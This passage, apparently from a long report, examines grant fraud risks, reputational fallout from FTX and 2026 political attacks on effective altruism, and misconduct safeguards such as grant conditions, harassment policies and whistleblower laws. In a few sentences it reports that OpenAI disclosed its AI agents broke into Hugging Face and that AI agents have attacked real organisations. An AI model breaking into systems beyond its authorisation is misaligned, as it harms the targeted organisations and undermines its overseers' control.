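The calculation also weakens one of the replies to Kuhn, that funders' high rejection rates show they are careful. The result depends on how much more often funders accept sincere applicants than insincere ones, which a rejection rate doesn't measure. A funder that accepted 10% of both groups would look very strict, but if a quarter of its applicants were insincere, a quarter of its grants would still go to them.

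Real rates of insincerity are unknown, and 5% and 25% could both be far too high.

### Whether anyone has misused an AI safety grant

There seems to be no well-documented case of someone faking an interest in AI safety to get a grant, or of a grantee spending an AI safety grant on something unrelated. Ziz LaSota and others accused CFAR and MIRI of misusing donations, but this remains an allegation. At FTX, the donor committed the fraud. The dispute over Intentional Insights took place within the wider EA movement, and Kuhn did not present it as a case of misspent AI safety money.

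The lack of cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A funder that discovers it has been fooled would be embarrassed to say so and might fear a libel suit. Few funders publish reviews of how their grants turned out. Exposing a grifter is also slow. Kuhn quoted a reader of an earlier post about Intentional Insights who thought the community had been too charitable and systematic. Kuhn agreed that grifters could exploit EA much faster than anyone could prove what they had done.

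Still, AI safety funding has grown several times over since 2017, and people in these communities write at length about one another's failings, so large-scale theft of grants would probably have left some public trace by now. Exaggeration and relabelling would leave much less, and both are probably common, as they are wherever people compete for grants. So far, there is much more evidence that people fear grift than that it occurs.

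### Remedies proposed in 2026

One remedy is for new donors to give through professional funds. Otherwise hundreds of charities would each have a reason to approach the same Anthropic employees, who often work very long weeks and mostly do not want to assess charities. A fund's staff can compare applicants, call former colleagues and remember who failed to deliver last time. Some donors will probably hire their own staff without being asked. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* expected a careful billionaire to set up a staffed foundation, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn kept control of their giving.

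Coefficient Giving's experience suggests that a funder can increase its grants without rushing its vetting if it also hires more staff. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled in size as its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and staff judged the grants about as good as before. However, they were assessing their own work, and the team still had only three people investigating grants in late 2025, or nearly $50 million in grants per person.

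Others want fundraisers to agree on norms of honesty. Under these norms, a charity would describe a project's real aim, even if a different aim would please the donor more. It would not ask for a meeting to get advice when it wanted money, and its staff would not befriend donors in order to pitch to them later. Proponents argue that honesty is both decent and in charities' own interest, because a donor who feels tricked one year may give nothing to any charity the next. Such norms could reduce exaggeration and relabelling by people who care what their colleagues think, but they offer almost no protection against an outsider who plans to take one grant and disappear.

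A third group of proposals would make funding depend on evidence of work. Funders can offer prizes for finished results or release a large grant in stages. The commenter who explained why neglected areas are easy to game suggested asking for "proof of novel work", such as an insightful report or a useful side project that others had not done. This would stop an applicant who has learned only the right words to say. But it favours people who can afford to work unpaid, and a polished report is weaker proof now that AI systems can write one in minutes.

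The most elaborate proposal would hold a laboratory's grant in escrow and release it only while sensors on its computer chips confirm that it is running the safety work it promised. Payments would stop within milliseconds of a breach. The sensors might show which programs the laboratory ran, but not whether the research was any good, and many AI safety grants pay for people whose work chips could not verify.

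Open regranting gives many people small budgets for making grants, as the FTX Future Fund did and Manifund still does. A regrantor who has worked with an applicant may know more about that person's sincerity than any committee could learn from a form. This closeness also makes it easier to fund friends, so regrantors should publish their reasons for each grant and any personal ties to the applicant. One supporter of the FTX programme called it a huge improvement that let people make high-risk, high-reward bets, while accepting that it allowed some grift. Someone who nearly received one of its grants guessed that the programme wasted a lot of money.

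### What tighter gates would cost

CitizenTen argued that responding to the 2022 warnings by funding only safe projects would make EA as timid as other institutions, and that loyalty tests would drive out people who disagreed with the majority. CitizenTen also wanted funders to keep backing very young people, citing Alexander Hamilton, who was running a business at 16.

Critics have raised a similar objection to the push for professional funds. They accept that giving through these funds would reduce grift, but expect it to lead to less experimentation and fewer departures from the consensus. There are few funds, and they often share the same views. Sending most donations through them would give a few dozen people power over much of the movement.

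Suppose the funder in the invented example, with 25 insincere applicants, tightens its checks so that only 20% of those applicants pass, but the stricter process also cuts the pass rate for sincere applicants from 90% to 60%. Bad grants fall from 12.5 to 5, and good grants fall from 67.5 to 45, so the funder loses three good projects for every bad one it stops. That would be a poor trade if a bad grant only wastes a salary, but it might be worthwhile if insincere grantees go on to gain the kind of power that Kuhn feared.

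A funder can avoid much of this tradeoff by starting with small grants. It could screen applicants lightly, give $20,000 to everyone who passes, and review grantees closely before giving any of them $200,000. If that review stops 80% of the insincere grantees and 10% of the others, about 4% of the large grants go to insincere grantees instead of 16%, and 60.75 sincere projects still get one. A year is usually long enough to see whether a grantee has done any research, though too short to show whether the research will make AI safer.

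## What scandals do to the field's reputation

After FTX collapsed, many effective altruists feared that the public would hold Bankman-Fried's fraud against all of them. In September 2026 they faced a different threat to their reputation, when the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism as part of its case against regulating AI.

### How blame spreads

Blame spreads most simply through a shared label. Bankman-Fried publicly promoted effective altruism, so someone who knows nothing else about the movement may take him as typical of it. His fund also paid AI safety groups, and FTX owned shares in Anthropic. These ties make the connection more believable, because a critic can link the fraud to AI safety without saying anything false.

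Some people also gain from linking scandals to the field. A politician who opposes AI regulation may find it easier to talk about a convicted fraudster than about whether AI systems follow instructions. Such people will keep finding examples in a large movement. If one person in 10,000 did something scandalous each year, a movement of 30,000 would have about three scandals a year, even if its members behaved better than most people.

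### Why people keep quiet

When people blame a whole field for a scandal, everyone in it has a reason to want the scandal hidden. One woman told Bloomberg that others in the community had said allegations of misconduct were holding back AI safety.

Suppose that an organisation would lose one unit of public trust by admitting to an incident now, and five if it were caught hiding it. On average, it would lose less trust by hiding the incident whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If political enemies would use any admission against it, so that it lost two units by admitting instead of one, that threshold would rise to 40%. An organisation that cares only about its reputation would therefore sometimes do better to hide an incident. This calculation leaves out the person who was harmed and anyone the offender might harm next, and they are the better reason to speak up.

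Friendship can have a similar effect. The blogger Venkatesh Rao, who has known many rationalists for nearly 20 years, admits in *EA Safety* (2026) to having generally avoided public criticism that might damage a friendship. Rao was describing disagreements about ideas, but someone who won't criticise a friend's ideas in public is unlikely to find it easier to report the friend's behaviour.

Leaders' silence after a scandal can also damage trust inside a movement. One commenter on *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 round-up of surveys, had lost trust because leaders seemed to stop communicating after the collapse, citing legal reasons. The commenter had expected them to say quickly what needed to change, and six months later could not think of any major change that anyone had made.

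### What surveys found after FTX

Most of the data on EA's reputation comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. The table gives its main results.

| Group | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EA community | December 2022 | Of 951 people who rated their satisfaction before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied, 53% were unchanged and 4% were more satisfied |
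| EA community | December 2023 to January 2024 | Average satisfaction was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 in late 2022 |
| University students | November 2022 to February 2023 | Of 233 who had come across EA, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
| US adults | February to April 2025 | Of about 5,600 people, 1–2% showed that they knew what EA was, and 65–70% of those viewed it positively |

The damage was clearest among effective altruists themselves. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports how their satisfaction changed after FTX's collapse. The share whose satisfaction fell, plus half the share whose satisfaction did not change, was 69%, compared with the 50% expected if the collapse had made no difference. This corresponds to a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a community's view of itself. Over 30% of respondents also said they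 had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders.

*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) found that satisfaction had not recovered a year later. Both surveys probably understate the damage, because people who had left in disgust were less likely to answer.

The general public mostly did not notice. Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 Americans in April 2022 for its report *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, and further polls up to October 2023 found no dramatic rise in awareness. People also tend to overstate what they know. The polling company YouGov found that about one in five Americans claimed to know of effective altruism, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* put the real figure at 3%, or about 1% under a stricter test.

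In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, 12% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They therefore asked people to explain EA in their own words. Only 1–2% could, or roughly 60 to 110 people, so the estimates of this group's views are imprecise.

People who knew about both EA and FTX liked EA less than people who had not heard of FTX. Under the stricter test of awareness, their average ratings of EA were 4.4 and 5.6 respectively. The 2023 round-up also found a gap in this direction, of about 1.5 standard deviations, with large uncertainty. FTX may not explain the whole gap, since people who follow financial news may differ from others in their politics or their view of billionaires.

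A national average can miss the opinions that matter most to AI safety, such as those of legislators' staff, machine learning researchers and possible donors. The round-up included second-hand reports that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but no survey to test them. When someone asked whether anyone planned to survey Bay Area technology workers and academics, one of the round-up's writers knew of no such plan.

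### Concern about AI is a separate matter

When Rethink Priorities described EA to people who had not heard of it, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively. This is weak evidence of attitudes toward AI safety, because the description was mainly about finding cost-effective charities and mentioned AI only as one example of a long-term risk. The idea appealed to 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, and support had fallen most among Republicans since the previous summer. The survey took place more than a year before the administration's attacks.

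Most Americans had never heard of EA, so their worries about AI don't depend on their opinion of it. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In October, *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that more than six in ten saw a high or very high risk that AI would make many jobs useless.

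Neither result shows that people support a particular law. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may want help for workers and have no opinion on safety tests. But the polls suggest that the public would still worry about AI even if a politician completely discredited effective altruism.

### The attacks of September 2026

In mid-September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the organisations linked to effective altruism that want tougher rules the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that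 the administration's main argument is that such rules would let China overtake the United States.

That argument is about policy, but much of the campaign was about what kind of people effective altruists are. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, a memo circulating in the White House accused EA of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser who does not work at the White House wrote it, though news reports often call it a White House memo.

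The memo is a clear example of guilt by association, because it could give readers a low opinion of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, without identifying anything he did wrong. It names him as one of the people who built the EA network and calls his family's links to it "the Anthropic knot". It also lists things likely to offend conservatives, including veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Amodei. It mentions Bankman-Fried without connecting him to those issues either.

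EA also drew criticism from people who were not conservatives. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. These critics disagree about a great deal, so partisanship alone cannot explain EA's bad press.

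### The charge that EA is a cult

The New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", and eNCA carried an AFP report in November on accusations of cult-like behaviour. Émile Torres, a philosopher once involved in these communities, has made the same accusation at much greater length. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) cites Bankman-Fried's fraud and leaders who praised modest living while enjoying luxury. Torres's examples include the $18.5 million that CEA's parent charity spent on a manor house near Oxford, and an alleged $10 million budget to promote William MacAskill's book.

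If these examples are accurate, they are good evidence of hypocrisy, but not of EA controlling its members' lives, which is what makes a high-demand group harmful. Most effective altruists can stop donating or attending conferences without losing their home, job and friends all at once. A few small groups on the rationalist side did have that kind of hold over people, and someone who lives and works entirely among effective altruists may also find it hard to leave. The charge of being a high-demand group fits those situations much better than it fits a donor who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities.

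Former sympathisers make a similar distinction. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, whose writer found the movement in the late 2000s through its pledge to give 10% of income to the global poor, calls the movement "once wholesome" and complains that it has become "entangled with cults".

### An alleged campaign for a slowdown

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claimed in October to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for slowing AI development. The article, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), focuses on an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, and the article links their leaders and funders to effective altruism.

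Some of these links are relevant. Readers of an open letter may reasonably want to know who paid for the organising, and funders close to EA support many of the groups that favour regulation. Other links are very weak. One of the nonprofits' leaders had an EA Forum account, which anyone can create. The same person worked from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which the article notes had received money from Bankman-Fried's fund, but that fund had closed in 2022.

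The links show that the organisers knew one another and shared some beliefs and funders, as in most political campaigns. A plan written before the break-in, for example, would be evidence of premeditation. Without such evidence, a simpler explanation is that people who already worried about AI reacted quickly when AI agents attacked a real company.

### How effective altruists answered

Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, treated the attention as a chance to explain the movement. He told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and that after several difficult years "we're on an up right now". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader or spokesperson, though this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader also means that nobody can apologise for the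 whole movement or expel anyone from it.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire EA, was less conciliatory. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) called the attacks "bad faith" and cited The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA support it, but he did not say when the polling was done. He also pointed to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has directed $1.4 billion to charities it expects to save more than 340,000 lives.

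Others regard the attacks as a distraction. Forlini describes them as a way to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and reports a fear that they could break up the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules. So far the attacks do not seem to have calmed the public, since hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began. The campaign may also have introduced effective altruism to millions of people who had never heard of it.

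### Whether misconduct makes the warnings false

Bankman-Fried's fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is no evidence about whether an advanced AI system would obey its developers. Singer's figures are not evidence about AI risk either, because malaria nets would save as many lives whether or not AI is dangerous. Singer makes a better argument when he points out that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that AI agents have since attacked real organisations. This is a successful prediction, although it does not show that AI will cause human extinction.

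Conduct matters when people have to take someone's word for a claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An expert examines it and warns that it is. The listener assumes the expert is honest, and that an honest expert would give a warning 80% of the time if the system were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. The warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate to 50%. If the listener then learns that the expert has lied for money, and now thinks there is a 50% chance that the expert would have given the warning whatever the examination showed, the estimate should fall to about 27%.

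Suppose a reader thought a danger was 20% likely before hearing someone warn about it. Learning that the person is untrustworthy shouldn't push the estimate below 20%, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. People who conclude from scandals that AI is harmless make this mistake. Bad conduct can be a reason to disregard a person's word, but the claim may have other support. For example, OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face, so nobody has to trust an effective altruist to believe it.

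Much of AI safety does rely on trust, however. Forecasts of human extinction depend heavily on the forecaster's judgement, and readers of METR's study of Anthropic could not see much of the evidence behind it. A hidden payment or an undisclosed job offer would be a good reason to doubt such a report. Sexual harassment by one of its authors would be a much weaker reason to doubt the report's accuracy, though it would matter a great deal in deciding whether that person should supervise anyone.

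Misconduct can also weaken a field's conclusions indirectly. If junior researchers are afraid to contradict the people who control jobs and grants, agreement among ten researchers may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

Rao's main criticism is that effective altruists, rationalists and much of the AI safety field are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at doubting the assumptions behind the numbers, such as which futures matter and who gets to set priorities. Someone might carefully revise a forecast from 80% to 60% without asking whether the question was the right one. Rao thinks this is dangerous in a movement that also feels a strong duty to act and is gaining power over AI. The criticism is sweeping, and many people in the field do argue about their basic assumptions. But it would stand even if nobody in effective altruism had ever misbehaved, and because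 it is about how people in these groups reason, it bears on their claims more directly than any scandal does.

### Dropping the label

Some organisations respond to EA's reputation by denying that they are part of the movement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he is not a member. However, TIME found deep ties to EA among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, is a leading proponent of EA.

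These statements can all be true, because EA has no membership list and people can share its ideas without using its name. There are also honest reasons to drop the label. Doing so spares employees who have nothing to do with EA from answering for it, and it lets people with different politics work on AI safety without joining a movement they dislike.

But outsiders can also use a label to work out where to look for shared funders, friends and beliefs. If an organisation drops the label, the ties remain but are harder to see. Critics who later find them can present them as a secret, which is roughly what the memo did with the Amodeis. The public would learn more from an organisation that disclosed its funders and its leaders' personal ties than from one that only claimed or rejected the label.

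Distancing also makes things worse for those who keep the label. If respected people stop calling themselves effective altruists, the best-known name still attached to the movement will be that of Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster. This had largely happened by early 2025, when 20% of Americans said they had heard of him, while MacAskill was about as well known as a person the researchers had invented.

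## Proposed safeguards and how far they reach

Effective altruists, employers, funders and lawmakers have proposed or adopted many safeguards against the kinds of misconduct described so far. Nearly all depend on a formal tie, such as a job, a grant or a conference ticket, so they work best inside established organisations and do little in the shared houses and social circles where several of the cases took place.

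### Minimum standards for grantees

Minimum standards are rules on conduct and complaints that a funder requires of every organisation it funds. They could spread quickly in AI safety because a few funders supply most of the money and could change hundreds of organisations' policies by editing their grant agreements.

Lorenz is trying to persuade them to do so, along with two partners. Sarah Gokhale, who runs events at Coefficient Giving, left CEA because of how it had handled Lorenz's complaint. Geetha, a PhD student in biosecurity at UC Berkeley, supported Lorenz during that complaint. All three are working on the project unpaid and independently of their employers.

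They take reports in confidential 30-minute calls. Callers can stay anonymous to two of the three but must identify themselves to the other, so that every report has a known source. The project accepts second-hand accounts if the caller has evidence. The three plan to use the reports to draft recommendations on complaints procedures, support for victims, and conduct at events and shared offices. They will then ask funders including Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to make minimum standards a condition of their grants.

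None of these funders seems to have replied publicly by early December 2026, six weeks after the call for reports. The three wanted to gather evidence first, so the lack of a reply is not a refusal.

Coefficient Giving already has one part of such a system. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* invites people to report ethical violations by its staff or grantees through EthicsPoint, an independent service that passes reports to staff who were not involved. But it lists no harassment policy or complaints procedure that grantees must have, although individual grant agreements may ask for one. The only usual check on an American charity before a grant is whether the tax authority still recognises it as a public charity.

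### How research funders do it

Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, has for years attached conditions on misconduct to its grants. Its *Bullying, harassment, abuse and harm policy* requires an organisation applying for a grant to confirm that the lead applicant has no current warning or sanction for such behaviour. If the applicant joined the organisation less than a year ago, Wellcome expects it to ask the previous employer. During the grant, the organisation must investigate complaints fairly and tell Wellcome about each formal investigation.

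The two main US science agencies have narrower rules. The National Science Foundation (NSF) requires grantees to report harassment by the researchers who lead its projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, also covers other senior staff. It tightened its rules in *Recent Updates* (2026).

| Funder | When the grantee must report | What the funder can do |
|---|---|---|
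| Wellcome | When it opens a formal investigation, and again when that ends | Reprimand the researcher, remove them from the grant or bar them from applying. Restrict or suspend funding to an organisation that handles complaints badly |
| NSF | Within 10 business days of a finding, a suspension or other administrative action | Replace the lead researcher, or reduce, suspend or end the grant |
| NIH | Within 30 days of removing or disciplining someone | Ask for a new lead researcher, suspend or end the grant, or refuse to let it move to another institution |

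Private foundations that fund charities tend to rely more on asking questions. According to its *Grantee Workplace Misconduct*, the MacArthur Foundation asks every prospective grantee about allegations from the past three years, including those on social media. If an allegation concerns the organisation's leaders, MacArthur asks to speak to board members instead. The foundation's *Grant agreement provisions* also require grantees to report certain official complaints about harassment, financial impropriety or breaches of duty by senior leaders.

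These funders mostly let the employer decide whether an allegation is true, and they judge how the employer responded. Open Society Foundations' *Allegations of discrimination including sexual harassment within grantee organizations* explains that an allegation should not automatically end a grantee's funding, and that the foundations keep asking about progress after a case has closed. This approach suits a funder that cannot interview witnesses, but it works only if the employer investigates honestly.

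### What the conditions have achieved

An accounting firm checked 100 grantee organisations for the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF Award Recipient Compliance with NSF's Harassment Terms and Conditions* (2025) and found that 47 had broken at least one harassment condition or could not show that they had met it. Compliance was weakest for conferences. Of 42 organisations with conference grants, 35 could not show full compliance, and 23 of those produced no conference policy.

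Eight of the 100 organisations had reported harassment decisions to the NSF. Three of them reported late, and two did so only because of the review. Most of the other failures concerned paperwork, and some organisations may have behaved better than their records suggest. The NSF Office of Inspector General reviewed only organisations with more than $1 million in NSF funding, which probably have more administrative staff than a typical AI safety nonprofit.

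The NIH has punished more people since it changed its procedures in 2018. Before then, it had never removed a lead researcher from a grant for sexual harassment, according to The Scientist's *Sexual Harassment Complaints in Academia Are Up Since 2018*. NIH figures presented by the Health Research Alliance (2024) cover 352 allegations of sexual harassment or gender discrimination from 2018 to 2023. Investigators substantiated 118 of them, and 84 cases led to a lead researcher's removal. NIH also took the accused off its grant review panels in 192 cases, more than were substantiated, which suggests it uses this milder measure without waiting for a finding.

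Times Higher Education's *Universities try to keep abusive researchers on major projects* reports that universities resisted in perhaps "tens" of cases, trying to stop a researcher from supervising staff while leaving that person in charge of the grant.

In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting* (2025), auditors counted 830 cases reported to the NIH, 699 by individuals and 131 by institutions. A funder that relied on employers alone would have missed most of these complaints. Institutions have to notify the NIH only when they discipline someone, so the difference does not mean that they hid the other cases.

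The auditors also looked closely at 15 cases that institutions were legally required to report. Four reports were late, and the NIH did nothing about the delay. It had no written procedure for responding to late reports, and it blamed a staff shortage for slow work on other cases. An AI safety funder that adopted similar conditions would need staff to enforce them.

None of these figures shows whether harassment became less common. More reports could mean more harassment or more trust in the system. Nobody has compared grantees under these rules with similar organisations without them.

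### Testing the rules on the earlier cases

If Wellcome's conditions had applied to CEA, it would have had to report its investigation of Lorenz's complaint in August 2025. They would have done little during the nine months before that, when managers had the document about her but opened no investigation. A direct line to the funder, like Coefficient's, might have helped more, because Lorenz or the colleague who told her about the document could have used it without CEA's permission.

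A duty to report investigations also gives an employer a reason to avoid opening one. UKRI's *Preventing bullying and harassment in research and innovation* calls instead for reports of upheld allegations, so an employer can investigate without triggering a report but has a reason not to uphold the allegation. A funder can weaken both incentives by taking reports from individuals and by penalising employers for ignoring complaints, as Wellcome can.

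A grant condition limited to employees might not have covered Alice and Chloe in the Nonlinear case, whose employment status is in dispute. A Department of Justice grant condition requires a policy on sexual misconduct and domestic violence that covers volunteers, consultants and contractors as well as employees. An AI safety funder could copy that wording and add people who live with a grantee's leaders. No grant condition would have applied to the San Francisco group house, which had no formal tie to an EA organisation.

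Rules also fail when the accused person leaves. The Cancer Letter's *House committee asks NIH about “pervasive culture of sexual harassment” in research* reports that the NIH said it could not inquire into allegations against an oncologist who had left an NIH-funded hospital a year before the complaints arrived. Since 2026, an institution that has begun an investigation must finish it even if the accused resigns. The NIH can block the transfer of the person's grant and share the findings with other institutions it funds. However, the duty to finish may not help someone who complains a year after the accused has left, because it applies to investigations that began before the departure.

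AI safety has no similar arrangement. The ban on Cotton-Barratt covered only Effective Ventures projects, and Riley's resignation from CEA did not oblige CEA to warn Riley's next employer. If funders shared findings, a person could not simply move to another grantee. But a wrong finding would also follow the accused, so sharing makes sense only if that person has had a fair chance to respond and appeal.

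### Evidence on what prevents harassment

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the research in their 2018 report *Sexual Harassment of Women*. NCURA Magazine's *NSF Award Terms and Conditions to Prevent Harassment* (2023) notes that Congress drew on the report in a 2022 law that requires the NSF to fund research on the causes of harassment and ways to reduce it.

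A National Academies review found that the best predictor of harassment was an organisation's climate, meaning whether people believe it takes complaints seriously, punishes offenders and protects those who complain. Harassment was also more common where men held most positions of authority. The review found no evidence that universities' existing policies had significantly reduced harassment. Many of these policies seemed designed to protect the institution from lawsuits. Training could improve people's knowledge of the rules, but there was little evidence that it changed their behaviour.

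This is a reason to doubt that minimum standards will work by putting a policy in every staff handbook, and CEA's experience is another. Lorenz notes that CEA had already updated its anti-harassment policy after the Cotton-Barratt case, and that the document about her went straight to some of the people whose job was to receive complaints. Robinson replied that it would be "naive" to expect ordinary training to solve everything.

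The National Academies' most useful idea for AI safety may be to spread out power over junior people. A student whose supervisor controls their funding, references and laboratory access risks losing all three by complaining. The review recommended giving students several mentors and, where possible, funding that does not depend on a single mentor. An AI safety fellowship could do the same by paying fellows directly and letting them change mentors without giving a reason. This would have helped the woman who kept losing mentors after rejecting their advances, although it would not have prevented the advances.

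The review also recommended anonymous surveys, regular public reports on how an institution handles complaints, and ways to get confidential advice without starting a formal case. Most of its evidence came from universities, the military and large workplaces. A five-person nonprofit cannot run an anonymous survey, because the director would recognise the answers, but a funder could survey all its grantees' staff together.

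### Outside investigators, appeals and boards

An outside investigator can help when the people who would normally handle a complaint are friends of the accused or are implicated themselves. The investigator usually works for the organisation's board, which decides how to respond. Sanctions can go as far as dismissal, but they only apply to people the organisation employs or admits to its events.

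The two investigations at CEA show how much depends on the details of how an investigation is run. CEA's own lawyers did the interviews for the first, and Lorenz did not see the document at the centre of her complaint before the decision. The second investigator criticised this. Lorenz had appealed partly because she wanted written findings directly from someone outside CEA.

An organisation can settle most of these details before anyone complains. It can decide that the investigator conducts the interviews, that both sides see the important evidence (with private details removed), and that the complainant receives a written summary of the findings. It can also name an appeal reviewer who took no part in the original decision. The accused needs these protections as much as the complainant does.

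A board can provide some of this independence, and unlike a personnel officer, it can dismiss the chief executive. But many board members of small nonprofits are unpaid friends of the founder, meet a few times a year and get most of their information from the chief executive. Karnofsky has written that nonprofit boards have great power but little engagement and almost no accountability. Coefficient Giving recommends his essay and other advice on boards to its grantees, but does not require them to follow it.

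At least one board member should therefore have no financial, romantic or housing tie to the founder, and staff should know how to reach that person. This safeguard would not have been enough in the Cotton-Barratt case, where the accused was a board member.

### Rules on dating, housing and hiring

Many employers forbid managers from dating people they supervise, or require them to disclose the relationship so that someone else can take over as manager. The employer can enforce these rules by moving, disciplining or dismissing the manager. A funder can apply the same principle to its grantmakers, who have power over people outside the organisation.

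Coefficient Giving requires its grant investigators to list personal ties, including "any other interests" that might create a conflict, but it does not expressly mention housemates. It would be better to name housemates in a field where people find homes through work. A housemate may be neither a partner nor a close friend but still have a lot to lose if the other person gets no grant.

Written rules are most useful where they remove an awkward decision. A nonprofit with a rule against putting job candidates up in a manager's home would book a hotel without accusing the manager of anything. Such a rule would have prevented the most alarming part of the Cotton-Barratt case. A similar rule could require employers to pay staff enough cash to rent their own rooms, even if some choose to live together.

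CEA's new policy on professional and personal interactions is an attempt to write such rules. Lorenz thinks it is ineffective because CEA's earlier policies were clear enough about what managers should have done. She is probably right about her own case. A policy on relationships is more useful for guiding people who are unsure what is allowed than for stopping someone who ignores the rules.

Rules are harder to write for people who do not work together yet. A senior researcher at a party may have no authority over a student today but may review her grant next year. Nobody can ban every relationship between people who might one day work together. The researcher can still decline to review her grant, and he can wait longer before asking out someone who has come to him for career advice. No employer can make him wait, so whether he does depends on what his colleagues will tolerate.

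### Events and volunteer groups

Organisers of conferences and volunteer groups can exclude people, but they cannot dismiss them from their jobs. The *Sexual Harassment Policy* of PauseAI, a campaign group, covers harassment by members wherever it takes place, so a member could complain about something that happened at a private party.

A designated contact replies to each report within three working days, can keep people apart while investigating, and interviews both sides. Sanctions range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. The person who complained can withdraw the complaint, but PauseAI may still pursue it if others seem to be at risk. The policy forbids retaliation and knowingly false reports, but not mistaken or unproven reports made in good faith.

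The weakest part of PauseAI's complaints procedure is its independence. The same contact receives the complaint, investigates it and decides the outcome, sometimes with the leadership. Complaints about that contact or a senior leader are meant to go to an outside adviser, who also hears appeals, but PauseAI lists the adviser as "to be confirmed". Until someone fills the role, the contact and senior leaders have less oversight than anyone else the procedure covers.

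Small groups could share an adviser, who could notice if three groups each received one complaint about the same person. The groups would have to agree in advance what information they could pass on. A banned person could still attend parties whose hosts belong to none of the groups.

### Who whistleblower laws protect

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for stronger legal protection for people who report dangers at AI companies. *FLI Praises AI Whistleblowers While Calling for Stronger Protections and Regulation* (Aguirre, 2024) cited reports that companies had rushed safety tests and tried to stop employees from speaking publicly.

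California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides some of that protection. It bars developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic danger is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give the covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

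Very little of the conduct in the earlier cases would fall under these whistleblower protections. A company safety researcher who reports sexual harassment is not reporting a catastrophic danger. Someone at a five-person nonprofit does not work for a developer of large models, and SB 53's employee protections do not cover outside contractors.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees, including those at small organisations, who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager. New York's equivalent also covers many independent contractors. The European Union's whistleblower rules extend to contractors, volunteers and trainees who report breaches of certain EU laws, though generally only organisations with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel.

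Laws against harassment also have gaps. The main US federal law on workplace discrimination applies only to employers with at least 15 staff, which excludes most AI safety nonprofits. California's ban on workplace harassment applies to employers with as few as one employee, and protects contractors, volunteers and unpaid interns. So a contractor in Berkeley may be able to bring a harassment claim that they could not bring in a state with weaker laws.

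A grantee who works alone has no employer to sue, and most whistleblower laws do not stop a private funder from rejecting their next application. A housemate who reports a co-leader of the house may have rights as a tenant or crime victim but no protection as a whistleblower. A second funder or a friend who can house them often helps these people more than the law does.

### Agreements not to criticise

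Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticise an organisation, often after they leave it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released most former employees from these agreements.

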